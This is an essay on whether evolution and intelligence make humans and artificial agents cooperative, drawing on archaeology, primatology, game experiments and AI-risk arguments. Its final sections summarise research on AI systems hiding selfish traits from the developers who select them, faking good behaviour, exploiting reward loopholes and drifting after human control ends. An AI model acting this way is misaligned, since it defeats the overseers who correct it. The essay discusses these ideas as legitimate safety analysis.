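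The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone. Altruists who wouldn't fight lost out to selfish members of their own group, and hostile people who weren't altruists gave up the benefits of trade without winning any wars. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, which also worked against parochial altruism.

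In the model's warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles considered this modest because they estimated the real figure at more than three times that. But if all violence caused only 2 to 8 percent of deaths among prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and much of that violence was homicide, the model needs about as much war as the evidence allows, or more. Choi and Bowles also had no evidence that genes for this kind of parochialism or altruism exist.

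### How much altruism war could support

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, asked how costly an altruistic trait could be and still spread through war. For large groups, his answer comes to

c* = 4dλ × F/(1 − F)

Here c* is the largest fraction by which the trait can reduce a person's expected offspring and still spread, and d is the share of deaths due to war. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. The last term, λ, measures how much altruists improve their group's chance of surviving a war. Bowles mostly set it at 2, which means a group with 10 percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent can expect 1.5 times as many deaths. In small groups c* is somewhat higher, because altruists benefit from their own contribution to victory.

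F plays much the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. If groups are genetically alike, a gene's overall frequency stays the same whichever group wins.

Bowles estimated that war caused about 14 percent of deaths and that F, the genetic differentiation between groups, was typically about 0.075. With these values, by the formula, altruism could spread even if it reduced an altruist's fitness by about 9 percent. That is a large reduction, since without competition between groups, a reduction of only 3 percent would shrink altruists from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in 150 generations.

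Both estimates may be too high. The 14 percent figure includes the Ache, whose war deaths were mostly killings by outsiders with guns. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, report that critics consider Bowles's figures for genetic differences inflated, and cite a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest value of F was 0.002. Cultural differences between groups are much greater. Handley and Mathew found values between 0.087 and 0.215 for the norms of four peoples in northern Kenya.

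Putting these values into Bowles's formula shows how much depends on them:

| Difference between groups (F) | Highest cost if war causes 14% of deaths | Highest cost if war causes 3% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Genetic, 0.075 | 9% | 2% |
| Cultural, 0.15 | 20% | 4% |

The Congolese figure may be too low for early foragers, whose small, scattered populations could have differed more from one another. With 0.075, the genetic version still allows a modest sacrifice when war is rare, but with 0.002 it allows almost none, even if war was common. The cultural row is a rough guide, because it assumes that children learn norms from their parents the way they inherit genes, but it shows why many researchers now prefer a cultural explanation.

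In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) say that most scholars find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's model implausible. The cultural version remains open, since people could become more generous to their own group and more hostile to other groups within a lifetime or a few generations.

### Competition between cultures

Migration mixes genes quickly, but people who join a new group often adopt its customs, so groups can stay culturally different for a long time. Customs that help a group grow, defend itself or attract newcomers spread. The New Atlantis gives the example of the Nuer of Sudan, who took over much of their Dinka neighbours' land in the nineteenth century. The Nuer's social structure let them raise larger war parties, and their beliefs and practices spread with them.

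The evolution of cooperation doesn't require people to act against their own interests. Among the Turkana of Kenya, a warrior who behaves like a coward on a cattle raid can expect his age-mates to beat and fine him. Once a group has such a rule, fighting may be safer for him than holding back. Competition between groups then helps determine which rules last.

Handley and Mathew tested this idea with the Turkana and three other herding peoples. They asked 759 people about 49 social norms and gave them stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger. People were much less willing to endorse cooperation with groups whose norms differed from their own. When cultural difference rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that they would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half.

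This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that competition produced the pattern. People may simply trust those who live by the same rules. Groups that lived farther apart also differed more in their norms, with a correlation of 0.93, so statistics can't separate the effects of culture and distance very reliably. The answers also show what people approved of in stories rather than what they did.

Böhm and colleagues tested more directly whether generosity and hostility go together. They measured how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a fellow member and an outsider. Among German students, and among fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, the more generous people tended to be less biased against the other group. Generosity and bias against outsiders are therefore not a single trait. But when the fans could pay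 to help their own side and hurt the other, both generosity and bias made them pay more, so someone with no particular dislike of outsiders may still harm them out of loyalty to their own group.

Chimpanzees show a similar connection between conflict and cooperation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *In the wild chimpanzees are more motivated to cooperate than bonobos* describes an experiment with model snakes. Chimpanzees, which defend territories together, were more motivated to warn others than bonobos, which don't. The researchers found no difference in social intelligence between the two species, so greater intelligence can't easily explain why chimpanzees were more motivated to warn others.

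### What a violent or peaceful past would mean

Even if early humans often fought wars, that wouldn't show that humans are uncooperative, because war may have made them more generous within their groups. The dispute over prehistoric war is heated partly because, as Glowacki notes in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, many people assume that how common it was has important implications for human nature, but it has fewer than they think.

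A peaceful past wouldn't show that humans are kind to outsiders. In the peaceful state of Choi and Bowles's model, most people are tolerant but not altruistic. They get on with other groups because they benefit from it, and they give nothing even to their own group. Real groups can also be friendly because they are weak. The Rendille of northern Kenya were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, a different people, than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew point out that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the friendship of their stronger neighbours.

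## Whether intelligence itself makes agents more cooperative

In these explanations, people cooperate because of kinship, dependence and the risk of punishment. Intelligence helps them remember who cheated them, but it isn't the reason they cooperate. Hall gives intelligence a much larger role. He writes that humans 40,000 years ago lived in tribes more or less constantly at war, and that our genes have hardly changed since but our ideas have. He concludes that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". He thinks AIs have a good chance of being morally better than people because they will understand more.

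fchaubard, in *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, argues partly from animals, since dolphins, elephants and some primates are clever and also show signs of empathy. The essay also suggests that treating others as you want them to treat you is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to do something else. But so is constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and an agent clever enough to find both still needs a reason to expect the kinder one.

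The AI ethics writer Nell Watson goes further and argues that a machine that recognises a provably better morality must adopt it, because refusing would be evil. Like the argument Dung discusses, this works only if the machine already cares about morality.

"Smarter" can mean having more problem-solving ability or having more knowledge. Hall's account of history is about knowledge, since he thinks our genes stayed much the same. Comparisons between species are mainly about ability, so they could count against the claim that ability makes agents more cooperative without counting against the claim that knowledge does.

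### Killing across mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) made the largest comparison, in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, and calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species. For humans, this included deaths from war, murder, execution and infanticide.

They then predicted the human figure from our position on the mammal family tree. The method is a little like guessing someone's height from their relatives' heights, giving close relatives more weight. It works only if related species tend to be alike. A score of 0 means that family relationships make no difference, and a score of 1 means that species are as alike as gradual change along the tree would make them. Lethal violence scored above 0.6 but clearly below 1.

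| | Deaths caused by the species' own members |
|---|---|
| Average mammal | 0.3% |
| Around the origin of primates (inferred) | 2.3% |
| Ancestral ape (inferred) | 1.8% |
| Humans (predicted from the family tree) | 2.0% |
| Meerkats | over 19% |

The meerkat figure comes from the same data, as reported in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). The predicted human figure is nearly seven times the mammal average, and Gómez and colleagues found about the same level in prehistoric bands and tribes. Their prediction's margin of only 0.02 percentage points mostly reflects how closely repeated runs of their models agreed, not how precisely anyone knows the natural human level of violence.

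Gómez and colleagues didn't test intelligence in their study. They tested two traits, living in groups and defending territory, and both were associated with more killing. The data also don't suggest any simple relationship with intelligence. Primates are clever and kill each other more than most mammals do. Researchers have rarely recorded such killings among whales, which are also clever, or among rabbits and bats, though killings at sea are hard to see. Meerkats cooperate closely to raise pups, but females also kill the pups of rivals in their own group, so a species can be unusually cooperative and still kill its own members unusually often.

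Comparisons among primates are more direct. Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, compared 45 populations of 23 species and found more conflict per group in species with larger brains. They found no link between brain size and the rate of conflict between any two individuals, or between conflict and how often the animals helped one another. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) looked at 38 species and found no link between cognition and how often males joined forces in fights. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, but these results give little support to the idea that more intelligent primates are more cooperative.

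Octopuses fit the pattern even less well. The common octopus has about half a billion neurons and can open jars and find its way through mazes. Yet most octopuses live alone, die soon after breeding and never raise their young, and some eat each other. In *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), Piero Amodio and colleagues suggest that octopuses' ancestors needed intelligence after they lost their shells and became easy prey. Some octopuses hunt alongside fish, though divers have filmed them punching those fish.

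A defender of Hall could say that octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, and so may fall below some threshold at which intelligence makes agents more cooperative. If so, dolphins and elephants may fall below it too. Both also live in groups, so their sociability alone could explain their empathy.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos make a better comparison because they are closely related and have similar minds. Their ancestors separated about two million years ago. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2010), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species 16 tasks. According to *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan*, chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better at tasks that involve understanding others, especially following their gaze. The latter paper adds that the differences may come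 from attention and motivation, not ability.

The two species differ much more in how often they kill. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities, watched for a total of 426 years, and four bonobo communities, watched for 92. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. They found one suspected killing by bonobos, compared with about 33 expected at the chimpanzee rate.

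Bonobos' social skills don't convincingly explain why they kill less often than chimpanzees, because the rate of killing varies so much among chimpanzees themselves. Eastern chimpanzees kill far more often than western ones, whose rate wasn't significantly different from that of bonobos. Chimpanzee communities with more males and denser populations had more killings. Wilson and colleagues think chimpanzees kill to eliminate rivals when the risk is low. When they had full counts for an attack between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the victims eight to one.

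Bonobos aren't especially gentle in other ways. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in zoos. They found no overall difference between the species, even in physical attacks, but female bonobos were more aggressive toward males than female chimpanzees were. In the wild, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues found that male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, fought each other more often than male chimpanzees did at Gombe, in Tanzania. According to Bryon and colleagues, the rate was about three times as high, though a comparison at two other sites found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees.

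Bonobos also use force to control each other's behaviour. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* describes a violent joint attack by several females on a male of their own group. Attacks on outsiders can lead to deaths. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) report that five bonobos attacked a female from a neighbouring community in 2024. Members of the attackers' community then carried off her 52-day-old daughter, who died the next day. No one had documented such a death in bonobos before. The researchers regard it as a by-product of the attack, partly because the female who ended up with the infant seemed to care for her.

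A common explanation for the difference in killing between bonobos and chimpanzees is ecological. Bonobos live where food is plentiful and evenly spread, and unlike many chimpanzees, they don't compete with gorillas for it. Females can therefore stay together and resist aggressive males. This explanation is still uncertain, but it doesn't require bonobos to be cleverer than chimpanzees.

### Fewer fights, but deadlier ones

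The numbers of fights and killings can differ so much because they are largely separate traits. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) studied 100 kinds of primates and found that those with more mild aggression weren't clearly more likely to kill. Killing adults is dangerous, and Majolo and colleagues think attackers benefit from cooperating and planning where to strike. Intelligence makes both the cooperation and the planning easier.

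In 2006, Richard Wrangham, Michael Wilson and Martin Muller compared rates of violence in chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees killed each other about as often as people in traditional societies of foragers and farmers did. But nonlethal attacks were between 100 and 1,000 times as frequent among chimpanzees as among people in a recently settled community of hunter-gatherers. If these figures are representative, a human attack was hundreds of times more likely to end in death than a chimpanzee attack.

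The lethal rates are averages over many societies, while the figure for ordinary human fights comes from just one, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The general pattern is more credible, because chimpanzees can usually kill an adult only if several of them hold the victim down, while one person with a poisoned arrow can kill another from a distance.

Thomson and Halstead give a similar explanation for why prehistoric people seem to have killed each other at a higher rate than the predicted 2 percent. They think human conflicts were unusually likely to turn lethal, not that people fought more often or especially liked killing. Intelligence enabled people to make weapons and carry out ambushes.

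If intelligence makes agents quarrel less but also makes each quarrel more destructive, the total harm can rise or fall. Suppose one group of animals has 1,000 fights a year and one in 1,000 is fatal, while another has only five fights a year but one in five is fatal. Each group loses one member a year, so the second is no safer even though it fights far less often.

### Intelligence in games between people

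Hall's evidence in people is a strong negative correlation between IQ and criminality. The correlation is real, but people with low test scores also tend to be poorer and have fewer honest ways to earn a living, and they may be easier for the police to catch. Experiments can separate intelligence from some of these differences.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published the best-known experiments on this question in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They tested participants with visual pattern puzzles, then put high and low scorers into separate sessions. In each session, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose until it was nearly universal among the high scorers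 and declined among the low scorers.

This is good evidence that intelligence can increase cooperation between roughly equal players who will probably meet again. But when the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50 percent, the difference between the groups disappeared. The high scorers cooperated more when cooperation was more likely to benefit them, so they seem to have understood the game better rather than been kinder. That fits Hall's claim that cheating is a mistake in the long run, but it also shows how much the claim depends on players being likely to meet again.

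Garett Jones found a similar pattern in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), which collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the college admissions test. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Jones compared universities, not individuals, and selective universities also have richer students.

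In a game that people play only once with strangers, cooperating earns no later reward, so a player who thinks carefully might be expected to keep the money. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). In one experiment, four anonymous people each received 40 cents and could put any of it into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four, so each cent contributed earned the group two cents but returned only half a cent to the contributor. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

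The result didn't replicate well. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments under a common plan. When everyone was counted, contributions under time pressure were 0.37 percentage points lower, whereas in the original data they were 8.6 points higher. The effect reappeared, at about 10 points, only when the researchers excluded everyone who had missed the time limit. Two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed it. People who answer quickly may simply be more generous, or less likely to understand the game, so excluding the slow ones makes the groups hard to compare.

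Rand's 2016 review of 67 studies still supported the original idea that intuition favours cooperation. Encouraging intuition led to 17 percent more cooperation in one-off games, but made no significant difference when cooperation could pay. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found that the effect depended largely on studies that told people to rely on their emotions, which participants may just have taken as an instruction to be nice. So there is little good evidence that thinking makes people more selfish. These games also provide little evidence that thinking makes people more generous when generosity doesn't pay, which would be needed to show that it makes them kinder.

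### Whether cooperation or rivalry made humans clever

Intelligence and cooperation could still be connected in human evolution if cooperation came first. Tomasello argues that dependence on foraging partners favoured people who were good at sharing goals, communicating and learning from others. In 2007, Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested part of this by giving a long series of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about objects, quantities and causes. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about a third.

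This suggests that our special advantage begins with learning from other people, not with general cleverness. It doesn't show that cooperation produced the advantage, since the ability to read others' intentions is just as useful for cheating them as for cooperating with them. The comparison may also have favoured the children, because they learned from their own species while the apes had to learn from humans.

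According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates evolved intelligence mainly because it helped them compete with each other. Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mostly for dealing with each other, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the 1980s. An animal that can deceive its rivals gets more food and mates, so evolution favours rivals that can detect deception, and then animals that are better at deceiving them. In 2004, Byrne and Nadia Corp compared 18 kinds of primates and found more reports of deception in those with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

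Both accounts can be true, because people who live in groups have to cooperate with the same individuals they compete with. Social life may not have been the main cause of larger brains. TheScienceBreaker's *food for thought recipe for bigger brains* describes a 2017 study in which diet, but not sociality, predicted primate brain size. The researchers suggest that skills for getting and cooking better food may have come first in humans, and social skills later. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, start from the fact that sound evidence supports each of the main hypotheses.

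None of these theories gives much support to the claim that intelligence causes kindness. If cooperation made our ancestors clever, it doesn't follow that being clever makes an agent cooperative, and a clever agent with a different history need not be. The Machiavellian hypothesis is worse for Hall, since it holds that intelligence evolved partly for outwitting others.

### The Waorani

The strongest evidence against explaining peace by inborn intelligence is how quickly rates of killing can change. Thomson and Halstead think these rates may have differed by orders of magnitude between prehistoric populations, and nobody has good reason to believe that inborn intelligence differed nearly as much.

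The Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who hunt and grow crops, may have had the highest rate of killing on record. According to the anthropologists Clayton and Carole Robarchek, homicide caused about 60 percent of Waorani deaths over several generations. Most killings were part of feuds between Waorani families, though outsiders killed some Waorani too. The figures come largely from what older people remembered about their relatives, so they aren't precise.

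In 1958 two American missionaries went to live with one Waorani group, along with Waorani women who had earlier fled the killing. Other groups gradually joined the peace. The Robarcheks report that the rate of killing fell by more than 90 percent within a few years. No army had conquered the Waorani, and they had no police. Many of them had wanted the feuds to end, but any group that stopped first risked an attack by the others. The missionaries and the returning women gave the groups a way to contact their enemies and some reason to believe the killing would stop.

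As with the Ache, the change came too quickly for evolution to explain it or for schooling to have contributed much, and many of the people who stopped killing had killed before. The Waorani therefore had much the same mental abilities when they made peace as they'd had during generations of revenge.

But this case doesn't refute Hall's argument, which is about ideas. The Waorani did learn that their enemies might also be willing to stop and that outsiders wouldn't necessarily kill them. Gómez and colleagues likewise found less lethal violence in states than the family tree predicts, and more than it predicts in chiefdoms. In Popular Science's *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other* (2016), Gómez says that people can change how violent they are by changing their social environment. Knowing how to build courts, or how to check that an enemy has disarmed, can save many lives.

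Pinker makes the best case that reasoning itself has made people more cooperative. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he points out that scores on tests of abstract reasoning rose through the twentieth century, and suggests that people who reason abstractly can more easily see things from another person's point of view. People can't easily justify hurting others while objecting to being hurt themselves, and education makes the inconsistency more obvious.

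It is plausible that rising intelligence reduces violence, but the timing fits poorly. The murder rate in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, while intelligence test scores were still rising. Some of the best-educated countries in the world fought the two world wars, with weapons that required advanced science. Knowledge seems to reduce violence when people use it to make and enforce agreements, but having it doesn't ensure that they will. Even among the Waorani, the peace had limits. In 2003 a party of Waorani men killed at least a dozen of the Taromenane, a neighbouring people who live in isolation.

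## From one evolved species to artificial agents

Old bones and ethnographies are evidence about only one species. To support claims about artificial agents, we need evidence about minds in general, and one species provides only a little of that.

### One lineage, many societies

The Walbiri, the Jomon and the citizens of modern states all cooperate within their groups, but they aren't separate cases of intelligent beings learning to cooperate. They share the same ancestors, the same kind of brain and the same long, helpless childhood. If something peculiar to that ancestry made people cooperative, every society would have it, and studying more societies wouldn't reveal it.

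Suppose that if intelligence tends toward cooperation, there is a probability of 0.8 that a species as clever as ours would cooperate as much as we do. Suppose that if particular selection pressures made humans cooperative, the probability is 0.7. It is nearly as high because we already know that our ancestors faced those pressures. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then give the first a probability of

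(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

Human cooperation has raised this person's confidence from 50 percent to 53. If they mistook 20 human societies for 20 independent cases, they would apply the ratio 0.8/0.7 twenty times instead of once and end up at about 94 percent. The extra confidence would come entirely from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

Even 53 percent may be too high. However intelligent a species is, it can ask why it cooperates only if it cooperates enough to build up language, writing and science. If every species able to ask the question has to be cooperative, then under both explanations we were certain to find that our own species cooperates, and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

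Better evidence would be a result that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't. Clever animals such as octopuses and dolphins provide some evidence, but none comes close to human intelligence. An experiment with artificial agents could be more informative. Researchers could train agents without any human writing and without rewarding them for helping, make some far more capable than others, and see whether the capable ones help weak agents that can't repay them. If such help had a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second, seeing it would raise an even prior on the first explanation to 80 percent, and not seeing it would lower that prior to 20 percent. It would take more than ten independent species like ours to shift the prior as far. Today's language models are poor subjects for this experiment because they were trained on so much writing about how people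 treat each other.

### Mergers in the history of life

Agüera y Arcas and Richards and colleagues argue from the whole history of life, not from humans alone. In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas starts from the "major evolutionary transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995. In each transition, things that had reproduced separately combined into something larger that could reproduce only as a whole. The parts specialised, and the new whole had new ways to store and pass on information. Simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells into animals, and solitary insects into colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted eight transitions, the last from primate societies to human societies with language.

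Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to the series. In the Industrial Revolution, people came to depend on engines much as complex cells depend on mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and supply the cells' energy. He thinks AI comes next, as a partnership between people and machines. Like Zador and LeCun, he sees no reason for AI to share our urge to dominate, because AI systems don't compete with us for food or mates.

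His picture of early humans as egalitarian fits this outlook. His main example is the Pirahã of the Amazon, who share resources readily and have no ranks.

Richards and colleagues also argue that more intelligent species do not naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and that the reverse has happened. As plants spread during the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI was doing none of these. They expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, because AI needs people to supply its power and chips.

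This is the strongest evolutionary case for optimism. It requires only that people and machines have interests in common. But the transitions turned out better for the new wholes than for many of their parts. The parts lost the ability to reproduce alone, and often to live alone. Agüera y Arcas himself compares city dwellers, who couldn't survive without the city, to cells in a body. He also notes that evolution can favour the death of some parts, as when bees die defending a hive or cells die while an embryo takes shape.

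Cooperation between species can also harm the individuals involved. Agüera y Arcas cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that wheat domesticated people at least as much as people domesticated wheat. Farming allowed the human population to grow enormously, but it damaged the health and freedom of individual farmers for thousands of years. Agüera y Arcas adds that we don't think of battery chickens as big winners just because there are so many of them. A relationship between people and AI could likewise increase the numbers of both and still leave most people worse off.

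Mergers are also rare. Even by a generous count, there have been about a dozen in some four billion years. Species have met countless times in that period, and they usually ended up competing, eating one another or living as parasites. The history of life shows that a merger with AI is possible, but not that one is likely.

The Devonian plants show that a species can cause extinctions without superior intelligence, but they are an awkward example for an optimist because they also show that it can do so without hostility.

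The Pirahã don't fit the argument well. Their equality seems to depend on independence, since any adult can walk into the jungle with nothing and come out three days later with baskets of food. A merger takes away that independence. The Pirahã also expect people to manage alone. Daniel Everett, a linguist who lived among them, described a woman who screamed for a day on a riverbank during a breech birth. Nobody went to her, and the Pirahã stopped their foreign guest from helping. She and the baby died in the night. Everett also mentions the women's fields, so the Pirahã aren't purely foragers.

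### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses evolutionary theory to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits, whether or not they are alive. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy the ones that succeed.

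Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies would then favour selfish systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not anyone designed them to. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes win business that the law-abiding agents can't. As months pass without a serious error, managers remove human checks to save time and money. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. He also thinks this could happen quickly, because AI systems that design their own successors could go through many generations in minutes.

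In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which produced mostly obedient, friendly animals. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody directs it, but people still decide which AI systems to build, copy and sell. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI development even less like evolution in nature. Competition can also coexist with safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators enforce standards.

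This is a good answer to the claim that selection will make AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about whether AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and armies may want AI that kills. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI system that understood what its developers were selecting for might hide the traits they wanted to remove.

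Boudry and Friederich respond that a system would have a motive to hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but selfish behaviour could also arise from something other than natural selection. They deliberately leave out the best-known candidate, instrumental convergence.

They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human control. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) discusses a recent paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Müller and his colleagues warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.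 Szathmáry is one of the two biologists who developed the theory of major transitions, so someone can accept that theory and still worry about AI.

### When selection would favour helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when selection would favour AI that helps people. The model has many running copies of AI systems, grouped into lineages that share software and training. Each copy either provides a service to people or uses all its resources to produce more copies. The inherited trait is the proportion of a lineage's copies that help people.

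In a normal generation, a copy that helps people produces a fraction c fewer new copies than one that doesn't. But each generation also has a probability p of a shared failure, such as a fault in the common software, that hits every copy in the lineage at once. People then restore some of the copies, preferring those that have been helpful. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies without people's help.

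A lineage that grows quickly for 50 generations and then loses everything has nothing left, so helping people works like insurance. The lineage gives up some growth in good times to save more of its copies in bad times. If people always recognise which copies have helped, and offer nothing except repairs, the share of helpful copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p) × a

Here a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. A result below zero means that no copies help, and a result above one means that all of them do. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, the formula gives:

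| Self-repair relative to human repair (a) | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.21 or more | none |

Helping therefore disappears once the machines can do about a fifth of the repair work that people can. That threshold depends heavily on c, how much a helper gives up by helping. If c were 0.02 instead of 0.10, some helping would continue until the machines were about as good at repairs as people.

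In the model, dependence on people also isn't enough for helping to evolve. If people repair helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, selection favours no helping at all, because unhelpful lineages get the same repairs without helping. With the same values of p and c, selection favours helping only if people direct their repairs correctly more than about 86 percent of the time, even when the machines can't restore themselves. This weakens the inference that AI will evolve to treat people well because it needs them. Richards and colleagues could answer that a superintelligence would understand its situation and protect people on purpose, which Lo and Zhao's machines can't do.

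A more hopeful result is that if people also reward helpful copies in normal times, by enough to make up for what the copies lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. The domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe works in much the same way, as does a market in which customers pay for useful AI and can tell which AI is useful.

But Lo and Zhao find several ways the arrangement can break down. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone may benefit from it, so people who don't check can do better than those who do. If the number of machines grows faster than people's capacity to repair them, each machine has less to gain from being helpful. Punishing bad systems works only up to a point, because people sometimes punish good ones by mistake. In one example, honest systems do best only when the penalty removes between 12 and 56 percent of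 an offender's new copies. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is lower than that, and by faking good behaviour if it is higher.

Good behaviour can also fade after human control ends. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 5 percent per generation and that people no longer favour helpful systems. After 50 AI generations, which might span one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value.

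Even if some helping survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times with the same starting conditions and different random failures. In 52 percent of the runs, the machines became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. That percentage depends on numbers chosen for illustration, so it isn't an estimate of our chances. They also assume, rather than show, that AI working only for itself harms people, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

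### Social instincts and reward

Byrnes is worried about machines that plan, unlike the ones in Lo and Zhao's model. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he points out that an AI able to build companies or found new sciences couldn't be choosing its actions at random. Something has to explain how it finds the right ones, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

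One is that the AI has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. Engineers often build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it reward. Byrnes says that people who have worked with reinforcement learning know how readily the programs exploit loopholes. If the programmers penalise lying, for example, the program may learn only to avoid getting caught. If they reward it for making someone happy, a powerful enough version might drug that person. Humans also learn from reward and make plans, but our social instincts restrain us, and Byrnes knows of no way to give a machine equivalent instincts.

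The other explanation is imitation. Language models learn mainly by predicting what people have written, and since most people aren't ruthless, Byrnes doesn't expect their imitators to be ruthless by default. But he doubts that imitation can produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry without anyone to copy. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that decision would have to depend on whether the ideas help achieve goals. What the models had learned from people would matter less and less over the centuries.

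A reader of the essay reasonably objected that humans in the box would also choose ideas by their results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. If language models have picked up something like those instincts from human writing, perhaps they could keep them while they learned. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate a student before and after a month of mathematics, but hasn't learned the general process that changed the student. A new way of learning would therefore have to come from somewhere else. This explains why the effects of imitation might wear off, but not how quickly, or why developers couldn't keep renewing them.

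Developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and they use the resulting systems on problems that have no human solution to copy. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. Byrnes may be right that pure imitation is harmless and pure reward-seeking is dangerous, but the behavior of systems trained with both matters most.

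### Whether evolution succeeded with humans

Soares uses human evolution to warn that good behaviour in training may not last. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people invented condoms once they became clever enough. He calls the leap in ability that exposes such a failure a "sharp left turn".

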